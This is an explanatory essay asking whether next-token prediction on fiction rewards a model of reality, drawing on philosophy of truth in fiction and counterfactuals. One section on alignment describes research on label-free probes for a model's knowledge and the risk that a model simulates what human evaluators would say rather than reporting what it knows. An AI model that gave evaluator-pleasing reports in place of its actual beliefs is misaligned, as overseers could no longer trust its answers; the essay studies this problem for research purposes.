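# Does predicting fiction require a model of the real world?

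## The argument and the question behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by being trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The text includes encyclopedias, news reports, computer code and a good deal of fiction. On one common view, a model cannot get very good at predicting text without picking up facts about the things the text describes. Fiction is an awkward case for that view because it describes things that never happened. Some people argue that this matters less than it seems to, because stories change a few things about reality and keep the rest the same, so a model that predicts stories well still has to get reality mostly right.

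### Next-token prediction, loss and world models

This exercise is called next-token prediction, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the penalty, called the loss. If that probability was p, the loss in bits is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the passage's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this total.

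A fairy tale might contain the sentence "The witch left her bucket of water out in the snow overnight, and by morning it was frozen." To use made-up figures, a predictor that has learned nothing about cold and water might give the last word a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits, while one that has learned that water freezes might give it 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Learning that fact, which the sentence never states, reduces the loss on that one word by 5 bits.

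Better prediction doesn't by itself show that a predictor represents anything about water, because "snow" and "frozen" occur together so often that a table of word associations would do nearly as well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that plain counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough model of social structures and geography. But if the witch leaves the bucket in the snow and then moves it beside the stove overnight, "frozen" becomes a poor prediction even though the word "snow" is still in the story. Unlike the table, a predictor that keeps track of where the bucket is and what stoves do can handle both versions.

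A world model is what that predictor has and the table lacks: whatever inside it represents how things are and how they work, as distinct from how people phrase things. Li and colleagues offer a stricter definition for experimenters. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the text that comes out of it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns text into internal activity. The network contains a world model if some simple function g can read a simplified description of the world, φ(w), off that activity:

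g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g must be simple, because a complicated enough g could do the modeling itself. The model also counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute the same description directly from the input, which excludes cases like the word counts. Accurate output is not enough either. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to call the table a model of the game.

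Researchers still disagree about how far actual language models meet such a standard. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) cites some studies that report an emergent understanding of the world and others that find incoherent structure. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting sufficiently diverse text may implicitly teach a mixture of predictive models, including models of actions and their effects, though explicit training on records of actions and outcomes can improve on what text prediction teaches.

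### Why fiction looks like a problem

A textbook writer tries to state truths and sometimes fails, while a novelist is mostly not trying to. If a fairy tale says that the water had turned to silver, then "silver" is the correct prediction, and a model that favored "ice" gets a worse score. The score depends only on the printed words, not on whether the model's picture of the world is accurate.

Probabilities are a further difficulty. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probability of a word in a text and the probability of an event in the world are different quantities, and that, without a separately trained estimator, the sound way to get the event's probability is to have the model state it in its output. In fiction, for example, a hero who needs a one-in-a-million shot tends to make it. A predictor that used the real odds would lose about 20 bits when the shot succeeded, and would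 predict better if it learned which outcomes authors prefer.

### The argument in four steps

The argument that fiction nonetheless rewards a model of reality runs as follows.

1. A story or a hypothetical stipulates only a few departures from reality. A stipulation is a fact that the text lays down as true within it, such as the existence of a witch.
2. Everything else comes from reality. The philosopher Stacie Friend calls a strong version of this the Reality Assumption: every real truth holds in a story by default unless the work excludes it.
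3. That remainder affects which words come next. The freezing of water settles the end of the witch's sentence although the tale never mentions it.
4. So predicting the text well rewards modeling reality, because a predictor without the remainder pays a higher loss.

The argument does not depend on the author's honesty. Whoever wrote about the witch was not trying to teach physics and needed only a winter that readers would recognize. The conclusion is also fairly modest, because it concerns only what lowers the loss, which training may or may not find. But a predictor has less to learn if it can use one account of winter for every tale instead of relearning winter for each.

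Step 2 seems to be the most vulnerable step in the argument. The author's beliefs about the world, rather than the world itself, may fill in a story. An author who thinks that people catch colds from wet feet will write characters who do, and a predictor that expects this will have a lower loss. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues more generally that people carry a highly compressed abstraction of their surroundings, that their writing reflects this abstraction, and that language models learn to emulate it rather than the physical world.

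Li and colleagues' definition allows for this possibility. One of their examples is a network that other researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether the review was favorable. Li and colleagues count that unit as a world model, and the part of the world it models is the writer's state of mind. Evidence that a predictor has a world model therefore does not by itself show that it models the things the writer was writing about.

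A defender can answer with stories about mistakes. Suppose three children are sure there is cake in the cupboard, but the reader has already learned that the dog ate it. A good predictor will predict that the children find no cake, so it needs something like a set of facts separate from the beliefs of everyone in the scene. This helps the argument only to a limited extent, because the example doesn't separate the facts from the beliefs of the author, who knew about the dog all along.

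Some background facts hold in a story but do not affect its wording. The witch presumably has kidneys, and the light from her lantern presumably travels at the usual speed. If no sentence would change were these facts false, knowing them does not help predict the text. Step 3 therefore holds for only some parts of reality, and anyone who accepts the argument needs to explain which parts. It probably holds for hunger, weather and jealousy, and probably fails for organic chemistry.

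Finally, some genres may depart too far from reality for step 1 to hold. A dream narrative or an absurdist comedy can drop ordinary cause and effect between one line and the next. Fantasy raises a different problem, because many of its departures are conventions shared by thousands of books. Knowing that vampires avoid sunlight lowers the loss on vampire novels, just as knowing about ice lowers it on the witch's bucket. The loss alone doesn't show which of these facts is true outside the books.

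### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. One ongoing problem is getting a capable model to report what it has learned. Training on human ratings rewards answers that the raters believe, which goes wrong when the raters are mistaken or cannot tell what is true. Some researchers have therefore looked inside models for a "feature", a pattern of internal activity, that marks statements as true. They would like to find it without people first labeling statements as true or false, because nobody may be able to provide those labels for the questions that matter most.

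Collin Burns, who with colleagues devised the best-known method of this kind, set out the main worry about it in 2022. A model that predicts human text will presumably represent what a human would say, and a label-free search might find that instead of the truth. Burns guessed that the models of the time might have only this human-opinion feature, but hypothesized that much stronger models might also represent what is actually true. If such a model is given a series of questions too hard for any person, each followed by its correct answer, and then a new question of the same sort, the best prediction is another correct answer. A model able to work out that answer would therefore benefit from representing the truth. Burns expected only a few truth-like features and proposed telling them apart with questions on which people have no view. On those questions, the human-opinion feature should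 stay near fifty-fifty, while the feature for the model's own belief should clearly favor one answer.

A year later a team at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, cast doubt on both the method and the expectation. The method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". It then fits a probe, a small formula that converts the model's internal activity into a probability p that the text is true, by minimizing

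[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and the right-hand term is zero when the probe gives one answer a probability of zero. A probe that tracks truth makes both terms zero, but so does a probe that tracks any other yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an odd number of words. That probe would output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the number is odd, and the reverse when it is even. So if the method finds truth, it must be because truth happens to be prominent in the model's activity.

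Often something else was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly inserted a line giving the opinion of a character named Alice. The label-free probes then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the review. In a subtler version, Alice had earlier answered questions about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism, and had not yet given an opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, though other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probe in the simpler experiment may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. The experiments are stronger evidence that the probes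 can be distracted than that the model stores a set of Alice's beliefs.

To predict text from the internet, it helps a model to represent the beliefs of different political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so a test for consistency will not single out that knowledge, and there may be many such sets to sort through. Each novel adds the beliefs of its characters. If a model predicts stories best by using one shared account of reality and treating characters' beliefs as deviations from it, that account has a role in prediction that no character's beliefs have. If it predicts them best by using the writers' picture of the world, a search for the model's own knowledge may find human opinion instead.

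The identification problem was still open in 2026. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applied a newer label-free method to a task on which models far outdo people, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. It also tested the method on a case designed to fail, in which the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, since nothing in the model tied the sun to quality. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried a range of methods on political statements that carried one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Political leaning was the more prominent feature, and most methods found it even when prompted for accuracy. No method they tested was reliable under such conditions, and combining methods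 only partly helped.

Results from labelled statements are more encouraging. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on 1,600 statements labelled true or false, then had models play historical figures such as Darwin. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on in-character answers raised the probe scores of falsehoods its character would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model asserted the character's views with little change in its internal representation of truth. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may track something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The labels also reflect what informed people now agree on, which the experiment cannot separate from the truth.

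Asking the model directly has the same limit. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single stated probability from the best models recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many responses. A strong model's report is therefore a good summary of whatever belief lies behind its other answers, but that belief could still be about what people would say.

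*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that better feedback cannot guarantee the separation either. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other questions. An honest system and a system that simulates the evaluator then earn the same score, so a training strategy that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce either one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system simulates the evaluator. The theorem concerns question answering under feedback, but next-token prediction on human writing looks uncomfortably similar, since the text contains people's mistakes and a good predictor has to reproduce them.

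## What philosophers say holds in a story without being stated

Philosophers discuss step 2 of the argument, that reality supplies whatever a story leaves unstated, under the name "truth in fiction". Their usual example is Sherlock Holmes. Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions how many nostrils Holmes has, but readers know he doesn't have a third. They also know that he wears underpants, that he has never visited the moons of Saturn, and that his home on Baker Street is nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station. Philosophers ask what makes these things true in the stories when the text doesn't state them.

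A theory of what holds in a story without being stated needs a way of choosing which real truths to add to the story's own statements before working out what follows logically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains why adding all of them fails. In reality no detective called Holmes ever lived at 221B Baker Street, and adding that fact to the Holmes stories produces a contradiction.

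### Lewis's two analyses

The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, decided what holds in a story by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Lewis thought of a storyteller as someone who pretends to report known facts, so the worlds that matter for a story are those where somebody tells it and really is reporting known facts. Holmes has two nostrils in some of these worlds and three in others. On Lewis's first analysis, what holds in the story is what holds in those of these worlds that differ least from the actual one, so Holmes has two nostrils.

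Let T(f) be the set of worlds in which someone tells the story f as known fact, and let d(w, @) be the amount by which a world w differs from the actual world, @. Then, for any sentence φ:

"In f, φ" is true ⇔ some world w in T(f) where φ is true has d(w, @) < d(v, @) for every world v in T(f) where φ is false

A claim is true in a story if making both the story and the claim true would change reality less than making the story true and the claim false. Holmes doesn't have a third nostril, because that would be an extra change that the stories don't require. This test leaves some questions unanswered. Holmes has a liver, but it isn't true in the stories that his liver is average-sized, because worlds where it is are no closer to reality than worlds where it isn't.

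The formula has some unwelcome results. Suppose Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz. Nothing in Doyle conflicts with that, so the formula makes it true in the Holmes stories. *Fictional truth* (Franzén, 2021) discusses a worse case, which Lewis himself raised. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim after climbing down a rope. Readers usually identify the snake as a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and so cannot climb ropes. In the worlds nearest to ours, then, the snake did not climb down the rope, so the formula implies that Holmes got the case wrong, though he is plainly right in the story.

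Lewis's second analysis replaces the actual world with the beliefs of the community in which the story originated. Only overt beliefs count, meaning those that more or less everyone shares, that more or less everyone thinks more or less everyone shares, and so on. Let B(f) be the set of worlds in which all of that community's overt beliefs are true. Then:

"In f, φ" is true ⇔ for every world b in B(f), some world w in T(f) where φ is true has d(w, b) < d(v, b) for every world v in T(f) where φ is false

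So φ is true in the story if it would have been true had the story been fact and the world been as the author's community openly believed it to be. The exact number of Napoleon's hairs is no longer part of the story, because Victorians had no shared belief about it. Holmes solves his case, because nothing Doyle's readers commonly believed ruled out such a snake climbing ropes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists new difficulties. Victorian England was openly theistic, so God would exist in every Victorian novel that takes no position on whether he does. By the same reasoning, many works would contain ghosts, or women who are inferior to men, though no line in them suggests it.

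Lewis never chose between the two analyses and thought that readers switch between them. Each gives a different version of step 2 in the argument about prediction. In the actual-world version, the unstated part of a story is reality. In the belief version, it is a community's picture of reality, which may be wrong in places.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, added other stories as a source of background. Lewis had come to see fiction as a cooperative game in which the teller pretends to pass on history and the audience pretends to learn it. Players combine several sources, as real students of history do, so a reader can know that a dragon breathes fire even when the tale doesn't mention it. Lewis also described how the game could teach real facts. The author and readers may have an understanding that, on general questions, the fiction will not depart from what the author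 believes is true. Readers who know that the author is well informed can then learn the truth by working out what is true in the story. Lewis warned that this can also spread error, since the author may be mistaken or want to deceive.

### Minimal departure and Walton's two principles

The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan (1980) stated a similar idea as a rule in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure*. Whenever people interpret a message about an alternate world, they reconstruct that world to be as close as possible to the reality they know. The rule covers reports of dreams, wishes and fantasies as well as novels. Because it depends on the reality people know, readers fill in a story with their mistaken beliefs about the world as well as their correct ones.

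Ryan's later chapter *Possible Worlds and Cognition* shows the principle at work in unrealistic fiction. When Gregor Samsa turns into an insect in Kafka's "The Metamorphosis", readers use what they know of insects to imagine him with six legs and able to climb walls. They don't infer that insects in general can talk. Some critics have suggested a principle of maximal departure for strange or nonsensical texts. Ryan replies that it would give the imagination nothing to work with, since it is unclear whether the thing most different from an insect is a cow, a rainbow or the square root of −1. In *Gradual or Binary*, Ryan points out that even *Snow White* presupposes that apples are edible, poison kills and blood is red.

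Ryan finds a scene in *Don Quixote* harder to handle. An innkeeper asks Quixote for payment, and Quixote answers that he has no money because the knights in romances never carry any. The innkeeper says that the romances don't mention money only because the need for it is too obvious. Ryan agrees with the innkeeper that if a story contains inns, guests pay to stay in them. But it doesn't follow that chivalric romances contain inns just because Spain did. The principle is more reliable for inferring how familiar kinds of things behave than for inferring which things exist. That is fairly favorable to the argument about prediction, because a rule such as "guests pay innkeepers" can affect sentences in many stories, while the existence of any particular inn affects very few.

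The philosopher Kendall Walton restated Lewis's two analyses in 1990 without the possible worlds. Walton distinguished the primary truths of a story, which are evident in the work itself, from the implied truths that readers derive from them. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the primary truths of a fiction F, and let the symbol □→ stand for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The Reality Principle is then:

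q is true in F ⇔ (p₁ & … & pₙ) □→ q

The Mutual Belief Principle puts the same conditional inside a belief:

q is true in F ⇔ the society F comes from mutually and openly believed that (p₁ & … & pₙ) □→ q

Under the Reality Principle, readers suppose that the facts stated in a story are true and ask what else would then be true. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, they ask how the author's society would have answered that question. Walton thought both principles give wrong results in some cases and treated them as rules of thumb. He doubted that any single principle governs how readers and critics decide what is true in a story.

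### The sailors on a flat earth

Walton's best-known case against the Reality Principle is a story about bold sailors, told in a culture that is certain the earth is flat and that anyone who sails too far out to sea risks falling off. The sailors go far out. The teller doesn't mention the shape of the earth or the danger, because the audience already takes both for granted. The Reality Principle implies that the earth in the story is round and has no edge, but the Mutual Belief Principle implies that there is a precipice somewhere ahead of the sailors, which is surely how the audience understands the story.

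Franzén's 2021 chapter defends the Reality Principle by widening primary truths to include everything a text communicates, not only what it literally says. For example, someone who reports that Watson has 15 pounds in his pocket normally conveys that he has no more than 15. If the yarn implies that the earth is flat, as Walton says it does, then the earth's flatness is a primary truth, and the principle no longer produces a round earth. If the teller didn't imply it, Franzén sees no reason to deny that the earth in the story is round.

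This rescues the formula, but it moves the teller's beliefs from one side of it to the other. To know what the yarn implies about the sea, one has to know what the teller and audience believed about it. Someone trying to guess the next sentence would need that information under either principle.

### Friend's Reality Assumption

In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* (2017), Friend keeps Ryan's idea but gives up the search for a single rule of inference. Under the Reality Assumption, real truths hold in a story by default. Here, "P is true in the story" means that if the question came up and readers had to imagine either P or not-P, they would be obliged to imagine P. Readers can follow *Gulliver's Travels* without thinking about Gulliver's internal organs, but it would be absurd to deny that he has them. Friend takes Swift to say nothing about the color of Gulliver's eyes, so readers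 may imagine any color they like.

The Reality Assumption sounds much like the Reality Principle, but Friend uses *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* to show how they differ. In that novel, the earth is a supercomputer created by intelligent mice, and a spaceship travels faster than light by passing through every point in every universe at once. To apply the Reality Principle, a reader has to ask what reality would be like if all these premises were true. So much would be different that it would be rash to expect the hero, Arthur Dent, to react to events as people ordinarily do, and rasher still to expect it of the aliens. Yet readers expect both to react that way, and could make no sense of the book otherwise.

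On the Reality Assumption, readers start with all the real truths already in the story and then take out the ones that the work rules out. If R is the set of real truths and X(F) the set that the fiction F excludes, what remains is

R − X(F)

A wild premise excludes only the real truths it conflicts with. The mice and the spaceship drive exclude truths about how planets form and how fast things can travel, but they exclude nothing about fear or embarrassment, so ordinary psychology still holds in the story. The remaining truths serve as premises, which the reader combines with what happens in the plot to work out how Arthur feels about an event. The reader might do this by counterfactual reasoning, by asking what the author meant, or in some other way, but Friend claims that all of these methods need to start from the same stock of real truths.

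An example from *Implicating fictional truth* (Franzén, 2023) shows why much depends on what belongs in X(F). In a novel set in late 1815 in which Napoleon has won the battle of Waterloo, readers will infer that he still rules France as emperor. In reality the monarchy returned. Napoleon's victory doesn't directly contradict this, so readers have to think through its consequences to see that the restored monarchy must be excluded too. X(F) therefore can't contain only what the text denies, and deciding what else to exclude looks a lot like the reasoning that the Reality Principle describes. That principle does better than Friend's approach when the change is modest and its effects are clear, but worse when the premises are absurd and nobody could say what would follow from them.

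Friend also considers filling in what a story leaves unstated with the beliefs of the author's society instead of the facts, and rejects this partly because those beliefs cover too little. A reader of *Wolf Hall*, Hilary Mantel's novel about the Tudor court, who wants to know more about an event the characters mention should find out what actually happened. If shared beliefs filled the gaps, the reader should instead poll Mantel's contemporaries, most of whom know little Tudor history. Shared beliefs would also bring in too much that is false or repugnant. In stories from some societies, slavery would be just and comets would be warnings from the gods, even if the plot involved neither. Friend proposes consulting a society's beliefs only when some part of the story can't otherwise be understood, which is also how people read old non-fiction. The earth could then be flat in the flat-earth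 yarn, while the rest of the real-world background stayed in place.

These are good reasons for readers not to imagine that slavery is just, but a weaker guide to what an author will write next. A writer who thought slavery was just may let that belief shape who speaks in a scene, who is punished and who is thanked.

### Too many truths

Friend takes most seriously the objection that the Reality Assumption fills stories with irrelevant facts. Under this assumption, it is true in Voltaire's *Candide* (1759) that the Higgs boson gives particles their mass and that an earthquake struck California in 1906. Voltaire could not have known either fact. Critics make the same objection to the Reality Principle. Lewis himself remarked that even if a few purple gnomes were hiding in odd corners of the real world, there would still be none in the worlds of Sherlock Holmes.

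Friend replies that readers don't have to think about most of what holds in a story. The Higgs boson is in *Candide* only in the sense that, if forced to choose, readers should say that physics works there as it does here. Saying otherwise would turn the book into a kind of science fiction. Mentioning the Higgs boson would be just as odd in a description of Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire, yet nobody doubts that Gibbon's Romans obeyed the laws of physics. It is also impossible to tell in advance which facts will matter. *Candide* uses the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 to attack the idea that this is the best of all possible worlds, and a reader judging that attack might well think of later, more damaging earthquakes.

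Franzén's 2021 chapter adds an example from *Crime and Punishment*. Katerina Ivanovna has consumption, which is caused by a bacterium discovered only after Dostoevsky's death. It still seems right to say that modern medicine could have treated her. If so, she has the real disease, including properties Dostoevsky didn't know about. Franzén's later article makes the same point with *The Lord of the Rings*. The book gives Frodo an age, so it is also true in the story that his age has a particular square root, which Tolkien presumably never worked out.

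Franzén thinks Walton's objection to the Reality Principle fails for events later than the story. Walton had complained that the principle makes it true in "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" that Hillary and Tenzing were the first to climb Everest. But it's far from obvious that history would have run the same course if bears could talk, so the principle doesn't make the climb true in the story. The Reality Assumption does, unless something in "Goldilocks" rules the climb out.

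On a stricter view, only facts that matter to the work hold in the story. The philosopher Kathleen Stock discusses *The Prime of Miss Jean Brodie*, Muriel Spark's novel about a teacher in 1930s Edinburgh, in *The plot thins*, an essay for Oxford University Press's blog. She includes the effects of the First World War on its survivors, the city's class-consciousness and the history of relations between Presbyterians and Catholics in Scotland, because they are relevant to the novel, but excludes Venezuela's oil exports and the place where a certain motorcycle was made. Stock thinks that philosophers who favor minimal departure treat all stories as attempts to work out what would have happened if something had been different, when authors also write to frighten, amuse, arouse and indoctrinate. Some of these aims require readers not to think about reality. A romance that ends with a couple walking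 into the sunset gains nothing if readers estimate a 42% chance of divorce, and Agatha Christie's mysteries would suffer if readers dwelt on how many of Miss Marple's acquaintances get murdered.

Ryan answers a similar proposal from the literary theorist Richard Walsh, who holds that readers infer only what is worth inferring. She objects that Walsh gives no test for relevance. An inference is presumably relevant when it helps explain why characters act as they do, but to explain this, readers must already assume that characters want things and avoid harm much as real people do, which means applying minimal departure. On Ryan's account, the principle mainly rules out interpretations. It forbids a reading of *Madame Bovary* that depends on Bordeaux not being part of France, but it doesn't require readers to think about Bordeaux.

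Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for prediction, because a story's wording would be the same whether or not facts about Venezuela's oil exports or the witch's kidneys hold in it. The facts both sides accept are the ones that affect what characters do and say. Stock's list for *Miss Jean Brodie* is mostly about war, class and religion, which are rather different from the physics of freezing water. Her point about purposes also limits step 2, since a hero's one-in-a-million shot can succeed because the plot requires it.

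### What authors mean and what their words imply

Several philosophers think that the source of unstated truths is neither reality nor common belief but the person telling the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three accounts of this type. Gregory Currie appeals to a "fictional author", a reliable teller whom readers construct from the text:

"In F, φ" is true ⇔ an informed reader could reasonably infer that the fictional author of F believes φ

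An informed reader knows the relevant facts about the community where the work was written. Alex Byrne instead holds that something is true in a story if an idealized reader can infer that an idealized author is inviting readers to make-believe it. Stock argues in a 2017 book that, with some qualifications, what is true in a fiction is what the real author intended readers to imagine.

Such accounts handle some cases that are difficult for Lewis. When a narrator is mad or lying, Currie's readers can consider the teller behind the narrator instead. No possible world can make a story's contradiction true, but a person can perhaps believe one. Symbols are another example. Stock takes the recurring boxes and enclosures in Charlotte Brontë's *Villette* to indicate something about the heroine's repressed sexuality, although boxes in a real person's life indicate nothing of the kind.

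Facts that the author didn't know are harder for these accounts. Dostoevsky had no belief or specific intention about the bacterium in Katerina Ivanovna's lungs, so neither can explain why it is there in the story. Stock allows that an author can signal that some part of a story works as the actual world does. In a 2023 article, Franzén objects that she doesn't explain how authors send this signal, and that her view wrongly predicts there could be stories in which reality plays no part. Friend objects that tying a story to its author's intentions rules out readings that ought to stay open. Mark Twain apparently meant readers to laugh at the escaped slave Jim near the end of *Huckleberry Finn*. Readers today may imagine that Jim is suffering underneath, and Friend thinks a theory of fictional truth shouldn't rule out that reading.

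Franzén proposed in 2023 that most unstated truths in a story come from the ordinary way people understand one another. In conversation, listeners infer much that speakers imply without saying, which philosophers call conversational implicature. A novelist only pretends to assert things, but readers who play along make the same inferences within the pretense. Franzén relies on the linguist Stephen Levinson's rule of thumb that "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified." Watson describes Holmes as a man and mentions nothing odd about his nose, so Holmes has a normal nose. Watson also chronicles Holmes's cases, and leaving out a trip to Saturn would mislead his readers, much as a man would mislead his sibling by talking on the phone for half an hour without mentioning that his partner had just died. Readers can therefore infer that Holmes took no such trip. Similarly, an author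 who mentions consumption without qualification, as in Katerina Ivanovna's case, implies the normal kind, with whatever properties it really has.

The same approach explains how readers understand a death in Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*. Mrs. Verloc, who has killed her husband and fears the gallows, leaves for the Continent, and a newspaper headline then reports the suicide of a lady passenger from a cross-Channel boat. In real life this would be weak evidence that the passenger was Mrs. Verloc, since another distraught passenger might have crossed that night. Readers are sure it was her because a storyteller wouldn't mention an unrelated suicide. They need to know how storytellers behave to reach this conclusion, and relying on real-world odds would make it harder.

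If Franzén is right, the Reality Assumption follows from how communication works in general, and fiction needs no special rule for bringing in facts about the real world. But his proposal makes it harder to say that readers fill in a story with facts. Levinson's example, from the early 1980s, is that "He smiled at the secretary" implies that the secretary was a woman. That inference depends on what people expect of secretaries, which may be outdated or unfair. Franzén also concedes that stereotypes alone probably can't explain why Napoleon continues to reign in a story where he wins at Waterloo. In such cases, he applies the Reality Principle as a last step, after readers have worked out what the text says and implies.

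### What is still in dispute

Philosophers have not agreed on a theory. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, argues that Lewis's account withstands the standard objections if it is developed using the make-believe game in Lewis's postscripts. In a 2021 chapter, Franzén finds little disagreement between the chapter's version of the Reality Principle and Friend's view, except over whether the principle can be stated in a finite form. Friend and Walton think actual practice is too unsystematic for that. Philosophers also haven't settled whether irrelevant facts hold in a story or are merely missing from it, or how much authority the author's intentions have over a finished text. Genre conventions, such as the rule that zombies stumble rather than run, are also a problem for any theory that relies only on facts about the real world.

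Despite their disagreements, these philosophers all accept that readers bring a large body of unstated material to a story, and that most of it comes from reality or from what people believe about reality. Even Stock, who is the most restrictive, allows the First World War and the class system of Edinburgh as unstated content.

Philosophers disagree about whether these unstated facts come from reality or from common belief, but the choice often makes no difference. Doyle and his readers knew how many nostrils people have, so both sources give Holmes the same number. Only a story whose wording depends on a false belief can separate the two. Walton's flat-earth story does, but he made it up. "The Speckled Band" is a published example, if Doyle's snake is a Russell's viper. A reader who knew a great deal about vipers would have been less likely to predict the sentence in which the snake comes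 down the rope than a reader who knew nothing about them.

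## Thought experiments and other hypotheticals

In a hypothetical, the writer states a change to reality in an "if" clause or after an opening "suppose", and works out the consequences. Philosophers' thought experiments are hypotheticals, and so is a driver's remark that the car would have stopped in time if the road had been dry. Such passages fit the argument about prediction better than many stories do, because the change is usually small and explicit. In the driver's example, the brakes, the car's speed and the laws of friction stay the same.

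### How people evaluate an "if"

Philosophers call the driver's remark a counterfactual. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, quotes a three-step method for evaluating such sentences, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave in 1968. You add the "if" clause to what you believe, adjust your other beliefs just enough to keep everything consistent, and then check whether the "would" clause is true. For the driver's remark, you give up your belief that the road was wet, keep your beliefs about the car, and ask how far it would have slid.

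The recipe starts from a person's beliefs, so someone who is wrong about brakes may reach a wrong answer. To explain what makes an answer right, Stalnaker and Lewis used possible worlds instead of beliefs. Let f(w, A) be the set of worlds most like w in which A is true. Then:

"If A were true, C would be true" is true in w ⇔ C is true in every world in f(w, A)

The driver is right that the car would have stopped in time on a dry road if it does so in all the dry-road worlds that are otherwise most like ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Stalnaker allowed at most one nearest world, while Lewis allowed ties. Lewis also denied that there is always a nearest world. For example, there is no smallest amount by which someone could be over two meters tall. His formula for "if A were true, C would be true" therefore has the same form as the one for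 truth in fiction, requiring some world with both A and C to be nearer than every world with A but not C.

Ordinary hypotheticals leave a lot unsaid, as an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in a kitchen. "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" seems false, although it only adds a detail to the "if" clause. The first sentence depends on air that the speaker never mentioned, but which is present in the nearest possible worlds where someone strikes the match.

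The formula does not specify what makes one world more like ours than another. In *Ordering Semantics*, Lewis lists this among the questions on which theories of this type differ. Roca-Royes (2011) illustrates the difficulty with a rock that would have rolled down a slope into a lake if a bush had not been in the way. People who agree ignore the possibility of a massive block of ice where the bush was, or of different laws of nature under which the rock would float. Roca-Royes thinks philosophers still need to find out exactly what limits the possibilities people imagine.

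Warmbrōd proposed a rival account in 1981 that needs no ranking of worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people in a conversation make certain background assumptions, some of which may be mistaken. The counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be" is true if C holds in every world that fits those assumptions and makes A true. If A conflicts with the assumptions, people drop some of them, as they drop the one about oxygen in Goodman's example.

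### Lewis's kangaroos

Lewis opened his 1973 book on counterfactuals with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." He took this to mean that kangaroos topple over in any state of affairs that has tailless kangaroos but is otherwise as much like ours as possible.

To see why kangaroos without tails might topple, a reader has to know that an animal stays upright only while its center of mass is above the area its feet cover, and that a kangaroo stands on two legs with its body leaning forward and a heavy tail behind. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the body without the tail weighs 45 kilograms and has its center 5 centimeters in front of the ankles, while the tail weighs 5 kilograms and has its center 45 centimeters behind them. The two balance, because 45 × 5 = 5 × 45. Without the tail, the center of mass is 5 centimeters in front of the ankles, and whether the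 kangaroo falls depends on how far its feet extend forward and whether it can straighten its back. Kangaroos have long feet, so Lewis's sentence may not be true, and finding out would require measuring kangaroos.

The reader also has to know which facts to keep the same. *Counterfactuals* (2025), a university handout, points out that it would be wrong to answer that kangaroos wouldn't fall because they could use crutches. But the missing tails can't be the only difference from our world. At the very least, the blood that flowed into the tail has to go somewhere else, and the kangaroo leaves a different track in the sand. The answer also depends on how far back the change goes. If kangaroos had never evolved tails, they would presumably have evolved some other way to stand. People who accept Lewis's sentence seem to picture present-day kangaroos without tails, keeping the rest of the anatomy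 and ignoring the evolutionary history.

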